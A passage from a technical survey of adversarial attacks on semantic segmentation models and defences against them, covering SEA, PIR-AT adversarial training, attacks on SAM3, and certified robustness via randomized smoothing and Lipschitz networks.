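| Cross-entropy | 1.03 to 1.96 | 0.011 to 0.020 |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.064 to 0.123 | 0.006 to 0.011 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0005 to 0.0010 | 0.0012 to 0.0023 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.011 to 0.020 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.0001 to 0.0002 | 0.009 to 0.016 |

With q = 0 the order reverses, and the correct pixel's squared gradient is at least 40 times the wrong one's. The value of q also controls which pixels the attack weights most. The lower bound on the squared gradient peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.75 for q = −2. TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1, so it first focuses on pixels classified correctly with fairly high confidence and ends with the ordinary cross-entropy.

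### An attack aimed at mIoU

All these losses weight every pixel equally. This suits an attack on pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, but not an attack on mIoU, which weights every class equally. The mIoU is also awkward to attack because researchers compute it over all test images together, while an attack alters one image at a time.

Croce and colleagues got around this with an upper bound. For one class, let TP be the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, FN the number that it misses, and FP the number of other pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class. Then

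IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN),

and the right-hand side is the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging over classes shows that mIoU is at most the class-balanced accuracy. This bound splits into a sum over single pixels, in which each correct pixel counts 1/N, where N is the number of pixels in its class. The attacker can therefore use the masked cross-entropy with each pixel weighted by 1/N. Croce and colleagues counted N in the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

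Suppose 20 of 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the rest show road. Misclassifying ten pedestrian pixels lowers pixel accuracy by only one percentage point but accuracy on pedestrians by 50, so an attack using the balanced loss targets them first. However, the bound doesn't account for false alarms. If the attacker instead makes the model label ten road pixels as pedestrians, class-balanced accuracy is still 99.5%, while mIoU falls to 83%. Such changes add little to the balanced loss, so an attack that maximises it may miss other ways to lower mIoU.

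### The SEA ensemble

Croce and colleagues also improved the search. PGD sometimes got stuck whatever the loss, but a large enough radius always reduced accuracy to zero. They therefore ran 300 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the first 90 at twice the permitted radius, the next 90 at one and a half times, and the last 120 at the permitted radius. Each time the radius shrank, they projected the image back within the new limit.

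Their test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), runs this search once with each of three losses: Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced masked. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the worst result for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, a standard photograph dataset, allow about 10⁶⁹¹ combinations. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack if that lowers the overall mIoU. The mIoU usually stops falling after five to ten rounds. It may not reach the lowest possible value, so the reported figure can slightly overstate the model's robustness.

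### Two defences under the new test

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published DDC-AT, an adversarial training method that adds extra branches to the network and trains it on a mixture of clean and attacked images. PIR-AT is Croce and colleagues' defence. The table shows pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC, except for the last column, which shows mIoU under SEA.

| Defence and radius | No attack | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA | SEA, mIoU |
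|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 2/255 | 92.8% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DDC-AT, 8/255 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIR-AT, 8/255 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 34.6% |
| PIR-AT, 12/255 | 92.7% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

SegPGD had already brought DDC-AT's accuracy close to zero without SEA. DDC-AT does offer some protection at the tiny radius of 0.25/255, where Matyasko and colleagues found that the strongest attacks left it with 67% accuracy and an ordinary network of the same design with 32%. The choice of attack mattered more for PIR-AT. At 12/255, it labels most pixels correctly under CosPGD, but fewer than a third under stronger attacks.

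The 71.7% is pixel accuracy, which gives more weight to large, easy regions, and the model's mIoU fell by more than half from its original 75%. Part of the advantage over DDC-AT also comes from a newer network design. When Croce and colleagues applied PIR-AT to PSPNet, the older design that DDC-AT uses, it kept 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU at 8/255, which is the fairer comparison with DDC-AT's zero.

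### How PIR-AT trains a robust model cheaply

A segmentation network usually consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into labels. Developers rarely train the backbone from scratch, and instead start with a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. Such a network is accurate but fragile. The one Croce and colleagues used classified 80.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly without an attack, and none under attack at 4/255.

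PIR-AT, short for Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training, starts instead from a classifier already trained against attacks. The main classifier used had 72.7% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under attack. The decoder starts from random weights as usual. Training then perturbs every image with five steps of PGD at radius 4/255 and updates the whole network on the perturbed images.

Each attack step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so training with k attack steps takes k + 1 times the compute of ordinary training. The table gives this compute as the equivalent number of ordinary passes through the training data, along with pixel accuracy under SEA for one network design on Pascal VOC.

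| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Passes | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |

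Starting from a robust classifier achieves in 50 passes roughly what an ordinary start achieves in 300. Its only advantage is faster training, at least for perturbations up to 8/255. The comparison leaves out the training of the robust classifier itself, which is reasonable if someone else has already published a suitable one.

The first row may also explain why earlier defences failed. With an ordinary start, two attack steps and 50 passes, adversarial training produced almost no robustness, although a similar amount of training is enough for an ImageNet classifier. DDC-AT may have trained too little against attacks that were too weak, since it used three steps and 50 passes, and half of its training images were clean.

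Croce and colleagues also trained models with their new losses and found no improvement over cross-entropy. The losses help an attacker by reducing the weight of pixels that are already misclassified, but a model learns most from those pixels.

### Where the robustness runs out

The best model in the table loses 4 points of accuracy between no attack and an attack at 4/255, another 17 at 8/255, and another 44 at 12/255. The larger drops most likely occur because neither the model nor its backbone was trained on changes larger than 4/255. The model stayed surprisingly robust at twice that radius, but not at three times. Training at a larger radius might extend its robustness, but would probably lower accuracy on clean images.

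PIR-AT was also much weaker on ADE20K, a dataset of more varied scenes with 151 classes, including background. The model labelled 70.5% of pixels correctly without an attack, 55.5% at 4/255, 26.4% at 8/255 and 3.1% at 12/255. Its mIoU fell from 31.7% without an attack to 17.2%, 4.9% and 0.4% at the same attack strengths. Ordinary training gave 75.5% accuracy and 41.1% mIoU on clean images, so PIR-AT lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and mIoU by 9.4, compared with about one and two points on Pascal VOC.

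The number of classes probably accounts for much of the difference. With 151 classes instead of 21, each pixel has more plausible wrong labels, and an attack can more easily change the predictions of a model that is already unsure about many pixels. Increasing training from 32 to 128 passes raised mIoU on clean images from 25.2% to 31.7%, but lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 30.6% to 26.4%.

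### Is 71.7% close to the truth?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a better attack might lower that bound again. Only a certificate could rule that out. The next best evidence is that later attacks, built on a different idea, give about the same bound.

TsallisPGD provides such a test, and also shows how much of SEA's original lead came from its losses. Croce and colleagues had run SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, but their own losses with APGD and the shrinking radius. Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss the better search, with 300 steps each. These are the pixel accuracies of the PIR-AT model on Pascal VOC at 12/255:

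| Loss | Croce and colleagues | Same search for every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7% |

With the same search, CosPGD and SegPGD both become stronger attacks than the Jensen-Shannon loss, so much of their earlier weakness came from the search. Plain cross-entropy is still much weaker even with the better search, leaving the model's measured accuracy about 20 points higher than the other losses do.

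TsallisPGD produced the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of 21 combinations of model, dataset and radius, and the lowest mIoU in 13. Its margins were usually small. For example, at 8/255 it left the PIR-AT model with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for SegPGD. SEA lowered this to 71.7% with three runs, so a single TsallisPGD run doesn't replace it. Matyasko and colleagues also combined the worst results from several fixed values of q, which lowered accuracy to 71.2% at 8/255 and to 27.2% at 12/255, where SEA reached 28.1%. By mIoU this combination was weaker than SEA, probably because none of its losses gives extra weight to rare classes. The similar accuracies suggest that other gradient attacks of this kind would improve little on SEA.

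SEA has no attack that works without gradients, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that only hides its gradients. PIR-AT shows no sign of doing this. If its gradients were misleading, noise computed on another model might do more damage than noise computed on PIR-AT itself. On ADE20K it did less damage. At 12/255, noise from a similar adversarially trained model left PIR-AT with 57.4% accuracy, while SEA left it with 8.9%.

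### EroSeg and the problem of short tests

Newer defences haven't always faced tests of this strength. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, proposed EroSeg, an attack for use in training. It begins with correct pixels about which the model is unsure, often near the edges of objects, and spreads to more confident ones. At step t it attacks only correct pixels whose highest class probability is below

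1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t),

which is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. The idea is that segmentation models use the surroundings of a pixel to correct local errors, so an attack does better if it first turns the weak pixels and thereby removes the support for their neighbours. Object pixels also count more than background pixels, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. TsallisPGD works in roughly the opposite order, from confident pixels to doubtful ones, and nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

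The table shows mIoU for a DeepLabV3 network on Pascal VOC at 8/255, after training with seven attack steps.

| Attack used in training | No attack | 10 steps of PGD | 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| PGD | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 39.1% | 26.0% |
| EroSeg | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

EroSeg's clearest benefit is on clean images, where it recovers more than half of the mIoU that ordinary adversarial training loses. Under attack it gains less than two points over PGD training. The figures under attack can't be treated as measurements of robustness, because doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 removed a third of the remaining mIoU, which means the attack was far from converged. The attack was also PGD with cross-entropy, which had earlier made segmentation models look more robust than they were. Song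 and colleagues did not use SEA or any attack of equal strength, so the EroSeg model's 26.6% may be far above what SEA would leave.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a collection of published results, lists an mIoU of 43.7% for the PIR-AT model after ten steps of a CosPGD variant, compared with 34.6% under SEA. This gives an idea of the possible error, though the gap could be larger for a model that, unlike this one, was not trained against strong attacks. The SegPGD paper also reports 17.0% mIoU at 8/255 for a model trained with its own attack, but that model was tested with only 100 steps of SegPGD and was not released, so Croce and colleagues couldn't check it.

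### Attackers who can't see the model

SEA requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, which computes the noise on a substitute model, as in the attacks on private speech recognisers. Such noise often loses much of its effect between segmentation models of different designs, because they use different parts of an image.

In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make the noise depend less on the stand-in's use of the whole scene. Their attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each cell and blacks out the rest. It makes five such versions at every step and adds up their gradients. The stand-in then can't use the whole scene to recognise an object, such as using a rider to recognise a motorcycle, and the noise has to work on fragments.

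Using noise generated on an FCN network, an older and simpler design, SegTrans cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ network on Pascal VOC from 75.6% to 13.0%. PGD cut it to 37.7%, and EBAD, an attack that combines several stand-in networks, cut it to 25.7%. All the attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255, but the paper's noise measurements imply that SegTrans's changes had a root-mean-square size of about 7.5/255, compared with about 3.3/255 for PGD and EBAD. Some of its lead over those two must therefore come from making larger changes. MI-FGSM, a general attack, is a fairer comparison because its changes were about 6.3/255. It cut the mIoU to 24.5%, so SegTrans still did better.

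Song and colleagues also attacked DeepLabV3+ models trained against either a one-step attack or SegPGD, and the mIoU under attack stayed below 40%. They didn't test PIR-AT. The only evidence on whether transfer attacks threaten it comes from the simpler test by Croce and colleagues. On ADE20K, noise from an undefended model lowered PIR-AT's accuracy at 8/255 only from 69.1% to 68.6%.

In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can query the target model but sees only the predicted labels, not probabilities. The attacker can change about 5% of the pixels by any amount. In practice, the attack sets each colour channel of a chosen pixel to 0 or 255, which scatters bright or dark dots across the image and looks more like a faulty camera sensor than faint noise.

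SegPAR first runs the model on the clean image to get its predicted labels. For each predicted class, a small network then proposes dots within that class's region, learning by trial and error which ones work. RFPAR, an existing attack of this type, treats the image as a whole and tends to concentrate its queries on a few easy regions. SegPAR also replaces the usual reward, which counts every pixel whose label changes from one step to the next, with one based on the net increase in wrong pixels. Suppose ten pixels become wrong, six wrong ones return to their original label, and four switch from one wrong label to another. The usual reward is proportional to 20, while SegPAR's is proportional to 4.

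The tests used 100 images per dataset and at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows mIoU on Pascal VOC and on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

| Model | Cityscapes before | Cityscapes after | Pascal VOC before | Pascal VOC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 5.7% | 86.0% | 24.0% |
| PSPNet with DDC-AT | 71.4% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 10.1% | 86.1% | 23.8% |
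| DeepLabV3 with DDC-AT | 71.0% | 42.8% | 82.8% | 29.7% |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 34.1% | – | – |

DDC-AT helped considerably on Cityscapes, although it has almost no resistance to faint noise over the whole image. These findings are compatible because the attacks differ in kind and strength. An attacker with 1,000 queries and no gradients is much weaker than SEA, and has more pixels to search on the large Cityscapes images. Song and colleagues did not test PIR-AT, so its resistance to dots is unknown. SEA also lacks a gradient-free attack under the same limit on every colour value, and their attack doesn't fill that gap.

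### Models that segment whatever the user asks for

The models discussed so far use a fixed list of classes. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead outlines whatever object the user marks with a point or a box. SAM2 extends this to video, and SAM3 also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow bus" and outlines every matching object. Many other systems build on these models, so a weakness in one can affect them too. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) describes noise computed using only SAM's image encoder that also causes errors in models derived from SAM.

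Recent attacks on the family look for universal noise: one fixed pattern that works on any image and for any request. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) introduced such an attack on SAM2, called UAP-SAM2. For SAM3, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, exploited the way the model decides whether to show an object. SAM3 scores each candidate as

score = probability that this candidate matches × probability that the concept is present at all,

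and keeps candidates that score above 0.5. The second factor is the same for every candidate. A candidate with a match of 0.9 and a presence of 0.95 scores 0.86 and stays. If the attacker lowers the presence to 0.4, the score falls to 0.36, and SAM3 discards this object and all others of its kind, however good their outlines are.

Attacking this shared factor alone lowered SAM3's accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which rewards a model for finding every matching object with an accurate outline and few false alarms. SAM3 averaged 59.4% over five datasets before the attack. With noise limited to 8/255, targeting only the presence factor lowered this to 57.3%, while targeting the whole product lowered it to 18.7%. The full attack also distorts the image features and the outlines, and it needed only 100 training images. The same noise lowered the AP of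 the updated SAM3.1 from 45.8% to 13.7%, although the attackers hadn't used that model. When the noise was limited to 4/255, the full attack hardly worked, and SAM3's AP was 56.7%.

In video, errors spread from frame to frame, much as they spread across links in a network. SAM3 carries a memory of earlier frames forward, so when Wang and colleagues added the noise to the first 14 frames of a clip and left the 15th clean, AP on the 15th still fell by 10 points.

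A second attack, described by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, works on requests made with points, boxes or phrases. They trained the noise, with a radius of 10/255, on the requests that were hardest to attack. On single images, it cut SAM3's average mIoU from 81.7% to 2.5%. On video, the mIoU for phrases fell from 68.5% to zero. On one set of YouTube clips, it fell from 85.3% to 6.3% for points, but only from 88.3% to 39.6% for boxes. A box gives the model the object's location and size, so the noise presumably obscures less of the information the model needs.

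The two studies report different results for older attacks. Wang and colleagues found that UAP-SAM2, adapted to SAM3, lowered average AP by less than three points. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop UAP-SAM2, found that it cut average mIoU on images to 11.6%. Zhou and colleagues used a slightly larger radius and trained on 1,500 frames for 15 rounds, while Wang and colleagues trained every attack on 100 images for one round. The older attack may have needed more training, in which case the newer attacks' advantage is smaller than Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

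None of the defences in these two studies worked. Zhou and colleagues tried distorting the images and removing some of SAM3's weights, which worsened its performance on clean inputs without restoring it under attack. Wang and colleagues combined the answers to four phrasings of each request, but this lowered AP on clean images from 59.4% to 16.6%.

They also retrained SAM3's final layers on attacked images. AP on clean images stayed at 60.6%, but the original noise still reduced AP to 20.8%. New noise computed against the retrained model reduced it only to 32.3%, which means the new search failed to find the most damaging noise. An attacker who knows the defence can still reuse the original noise, so 20.8% is the better estimate of AP under attack.

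Neither study trained the whole of SAM3 against attacks, the approach that worked for PIR-AT. Their attacks are also milder than SEA in one respect, because they must use a single noise pattern for every image, while SEA computes new noise for each one. A defence that stops universal noise would still need to be tested against image-specific attacks before its robustness could be compared with PIR-AT's.

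## Guarantees for a whole output: certified segmentation and node labelling

A better attack can always lower a segmentation model's measured accuracy, but a certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a stated part of the output. Exact proofs work for small neural networks but become too slow for large ones. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), even a leading verification competition includes only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. Most certificates for larger models are therefore statistical, and the main technique is randomized smoothing.

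### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. It runs the classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

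Suppose the winning label has probability p among the noisy copies. An attacker moves the image by a distance ε, the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's move. For that classifier the label's probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For any other classifier the probability stays at least this high. The label keeps its majority while the result is above one half, which means for every ε below

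R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.674 and the radius is about 0.17. An attack of length 0.1 can lower the label's probability from 0.75 to 0.61, and an attack of length 0.17 can lower it to 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attack of that length is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 43 of its 255 levels. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the classifier less accurate and usually lowers p.

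Computing p exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate holds with probability 1 − α, where α is the chosen risk that the sample leads to an overestimate of p.

### From one label to two million

Applying randomized smoothing directly to segmentation fails. If the whole label map counts as one answer, noisy copies of the image rarely give the same answer. If each pixel gets its own radius and the smallest one applies to the image, a single unstable pixel makes the certificate useless. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) solved this in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* with an algorithm called SegCertify. It fixes a threshold τ and abstains on every pixel whose most likely label doesn't have a probability above τ. The remaining pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ).

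SegCertify picks a candidate label for each pixel from a first batch of noisy copies of the image, typically 10, and tests that label on a fresh batch of 100 or more. Using one batch for both steps would bias the test towards labels that appeared often in it by chance.

For a single pixel with τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, at least 89 of 100 copies must agree. But a street scene from Cityscapes has about 2.1 million pixels, and at a risk of 0.001 each, about 2,100 could be wrongly certified. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 98 copies. Fischer and colleagues used the Holm correction, which starts equally strict and relaxes as pixels pass. Once 90% have passed, 97 copies are enough. Both corrections give a 99.9% probability that the image contains no wrongly certified pixel.

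The number of copies also limits τ. A label with a true probability of 0.95 wins all of 100 votes 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote can't prove at this α that the probability exceeds 0.95. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for that threshold. In a test with 300 copies, accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed, because after the correction, 300 unanimous votes can't prove a probability above about 0.93 for an image of this size.

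The table shows results on 100 images per dataset. In the rows marked "shrunk", the network processed each image at a quarter of its height and width.

| Data and model | Radius | Correct pixels | mIoU | Abstentions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary | – | 97% | 81% | – | 0.5 s |
| Cityscapes, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 s |
| Cityscapes, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 s |
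| Cityscapes, σ = 0.5, shrunk | 0.34 | 82% | 43% | 13% | 71 s |
| Cityscapes, σ = 0.5, shrunk, 500 copies | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 s |
| Pascal Context, ordinary | – | 77% | 42% | – | 0.2 s |
| Pascal Context, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 19 s |

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise and makes the model usable at σ = 0.5. The drop in mIoU from 81% to 59% shows the loss in performance better than the drop in pixel accuracy does.

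According to the published theorem, a certified pixel keeps its output under any attack shorter than the radius. The proof supports only the slightly weaker claim that the pixel's majority label stays the same. Suppose a label has probability 0.80 and τ is 0.75. With σ = 0.25, an attack of length 0.1 can lower the probability to 0.67. The label still has a majority, but SegCertify would abstain because 0.67 is below τ. An attacker within the radius can therefore make SegCertify abstain on a certified pixel, but can't make it output a different label. This may be harmless for a system that treats an abstention as a warning, but a serious problem for one that has to stop whenever SegCertify abstains.

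Fischer and colleagues also certified models that label the parts of a three-dimensional object made of 2,048 points. With 1,000 noisy copies, the better model labelled 78% of points correctly, compared with 91% for an ordinary model. Noise does more harm here because moving a point can put it on a different part of the object and so change its correct label.

### One altered input for all the labels

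An attacker has to cause all the errors with one altered input, but SegCertify treats each pixel as if the attacker could prepare a separate image for it. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) uses the single-input constraint to certify many labels together.

Suppose ten web pages are so far apart in a network that no word influences more than one of their labels. Editing any four words in a label's region can't change that label, but editing five might. An attacker can edit five words in total. If we check each label separately, we can't guarantee any of the ten. But changing even one label would take all five edits, so at least nine labels must stay the same.

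In general the attacker has to divide a budget of B edits among the objects. Let bₘ be the number of edits at object m, let pₙ be the smallest number of edits that label n's own certificate doesn't cover, and let tₙ be 1 if label n may fall. The attacker's best division of the budget solves

maximise Σ tₙ, subject to Σ over m in region n of bₘ ≥ pₙtₙ for every n, and Σ bₘ ≤ B.

If regions overlap, one edit can count against several labels. If all ten regions contained the same page, five edits to that page might break all ten labels. Solving the problem in whole numbers takes too long for large networks, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions, which can only favour the attacker. In the ten-page example, seven edits then break at most 1.4 labels. This leaves at least 8.6 labels intact, and because labels are whole, at least nine hold.

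Graph neural networks suit this method because a two-layer network labels each node using only nodes at most two links away. On the citation network Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius from 7 deleted word features to 352, in 0.3 seconds. When the single-node certificates were instead based on bounds on the network's internal signals, the average radius for added features rose from 17 to 971. On the much larger PubMed network, a certificate took over five minutes.

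These averages weight each attack budget by the share of labels certified at that budget, so they don't measure how many edits a typical node survives. In the ten-page example, the average is 2 when labels are checked separately and 17 when they are checked together, although no single label is harder to break. The gain comes from large budgets at which the attacker can break some labels but not all. A comparison at a fixed share of nodes is easier to interpret. On Cora-ML, where the attacker could also delete links, the separate certificates covered half of the nodes for at most 6 deleted features, while the collective certificate covered half for up to 39.

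The method provides no benefit when the attacker can add links freely, because a new link can bring any node into any other node's neighbourhood. It therefore does not cover the kind of edit that comment spammers make.

### Noise that depends on the region

Most segmentation networks use the whole image to label each pixel, although nearby pixels matter most. For such networks, collective reasoning doesn't improve ordinary smoothing certificates, because these certificates limit only the total norm of the change. A change anywhere in the image therefore counts in full against the guarantee for every pixel.

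Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, dealt with this by varying the noise. They divide the image into cells and smooth each cell's labels separately, with weak noise nearby and stronger noise far away. The label keeps its majority as long as

Σ over cells of (length of the change in that cell)² / (noise in that cell)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

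When the noise is equal everywhere, this is the usual radius. Suppose an image has two halves, with noise of 0.15 in a label's own half and 1.0 in the other, and that p = 0.95. Breaking a label by changing its own half takes a change of length 0.25. Breaking labels in both halves takes a total length of at least 0.35, because a change in one half hardly affects labels in the other. An attack of length 0.3 can therefore break labels in only one half.

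On Pascal VOC, a small segmentation network with ordinary smoothing had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certifiable radius of 0.24. One setting of the localized method had an mIoU about 6 points higher and a radius of 0.25. But the localized method drew 10,240 noisy copies for each of its 15 cells, or 153,600 in all, while ordinary smoothing drew 10,240 in all. When ordinary smoothing also drew 153,600 copies, it was better over most of the range. Massena and colleagues cite a running time of about 20 minutes per image for the localized method on Cityscapes. On Citeseer, the localized method beat ordinary smoothing with the same total number of samples, probably because links are a good guide to which inputs matter for a node.

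### Limiting how far the output moves

Certificates for single labels need outputs with fixed positions. A transcript doesn't have them, because one inserted word shifts all the words after it, and neither does a set of detected objects. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead bounds the distance between the outputs before and after an attack, using any distance measure the user chooses.

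Their method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, whose centre is the smoothed output. Suppose a ball of radius r around the clean input's smoothed output would still contain more than half of the outputs after any permitted attack. The smallest ball for the attacked input then has a radius of at most r and contains at least half of the same outputs. The two balls must therefore share an output, so their centres are at most 2r apart.

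Finding the exact centre can be very hard, so in practice the method picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound from 2r to 3r. The method finds r with the same Gaussian formula as ordinary smoothing. If the attack's length equals σ, a ball must contain about 87% of the outputs before the attack, plus a small allowance for sampling error, to guarantee that it contains 55% afterwards. The complete guarantee held with 99% probability in Kumar and Goldstein's settings.

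For example, if the distance is the share of pixels whose labels differ and r is 3%, an attack can change at most 9% of the labels. The changed labels can be anywhere in the image, so if pedestrians fill 2% of the scene, the attack might remove all of them. The other 91% of the labels may also be wrong, because the certificate only limits how much the output changes. If 20% of the pixels are wrong in the smoothed output for the clean image, the guarantee allows up to 29% to be wrong under attack.

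Kumar and Goldstein present center smoothing as a way to avoid the abstentions of pixel certificates. That advantage doesn't seem to justify using it for segmentation, because in one comparison by Schuchardt and colleagues both SegCertify and the localized method gave better combinations of mIoU and certified radius. Center smoothing is more useful where pixel certificates don't apply.

### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

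When SegCertify abstains on a pixel, the predictions across noisy copies of the image are often split between related classes. If 55 of 100 copies give "car", 44 give "truck" and one gives "road", no single class is stable, but 99 of the predictions fall under "vehicle". In such cases, the method in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the broader label.

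Their algorithm arranges the classes in a tree. It uses a first batch of noisy copies to estimate the average gap between the two leading classes, and assigns the pixel a broader label the smaller the gap is. It then tests this label on a second batch as in SegCertify, with the same radius and overall probability of 1 − α.

To compare the two methods fairly, Anani and colleagues give less credit for broad labels:

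credit = 1 − log(number of classes the label covers) / log(number of all classes).

A correct label that covers four of the 19 Cityscapes classes scores 0.53. The table shows results for 200 images per dataset, with σ = 0.33, 100 copies and a radius of 0.22.

| Data | Abstentions, SegCertify | Abstentions, hierarchical | Average credit, SegCertify | Average credit, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
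| Cityscapes | 14% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 27% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Pascal Context | 31% | 26% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| COCO-Stuff (171 classes) | 28% | 18% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The gain in credit is small because the method changes the result for few pixels, and each of those pixels earns only partial credit. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, abstentions on the boundaries between objects fell from 19% to 14%. The method's practical value depends on the application. A car's planning software can use the label "vehicle", while a system that measures the area of different plants may gain little from "nature".

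The same statistical test works for other pixel maps. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) use it to certify which pixels stay among the most influential for an image classifier's decision.

### Certificates in a tenth of a second

A driving system can't wait a minute for each image. Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by building a network with a known bound L on its Lipschitz constant. They constrain each layer so that it neither stretches nor shrinks signals much, which makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a tight enough bound to be useful.

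A pixel's label can change only if the attack closes the gap between its two highest class scores. This takes an attack of length at least

r = gap / (√2 · L).

The method then certifies all the pixels together. An attack of length ε moves the whole list of scores by at most Lε, and the squared lengths of the changes at different pixels add up. An attacker can therefore break a set of pixels only if Σr² over that set is at most ε². If ten pixels each have r = 0.1, an attack of length 0.2 can break at most four of them, since 4 × 0.1² = 0.2². A program can find the worst case for a whole image by sorting the pixels by r and adding up r² from the smallest r upwards, stopping before the total exceeds ε².

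This guarantee is deterministic, whereas SegCertify's holds with high probability. The table compares the two on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel Cityscapes images, counting abstentions as errors.

| Attack length | Method | Certified and correct | Network runs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 53.5% | 60 | 60 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
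| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.9% | 60 | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

SegCertify did so badly with 60 copies because it has to correct for testing many pixels at once. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires τ = 0.80, and 60 unanimous votes per pixel are not enough to establish this for a million pixels. The experimenters therefore had to use σ = 0.4, and the extra noise greatly reduced accuracy.

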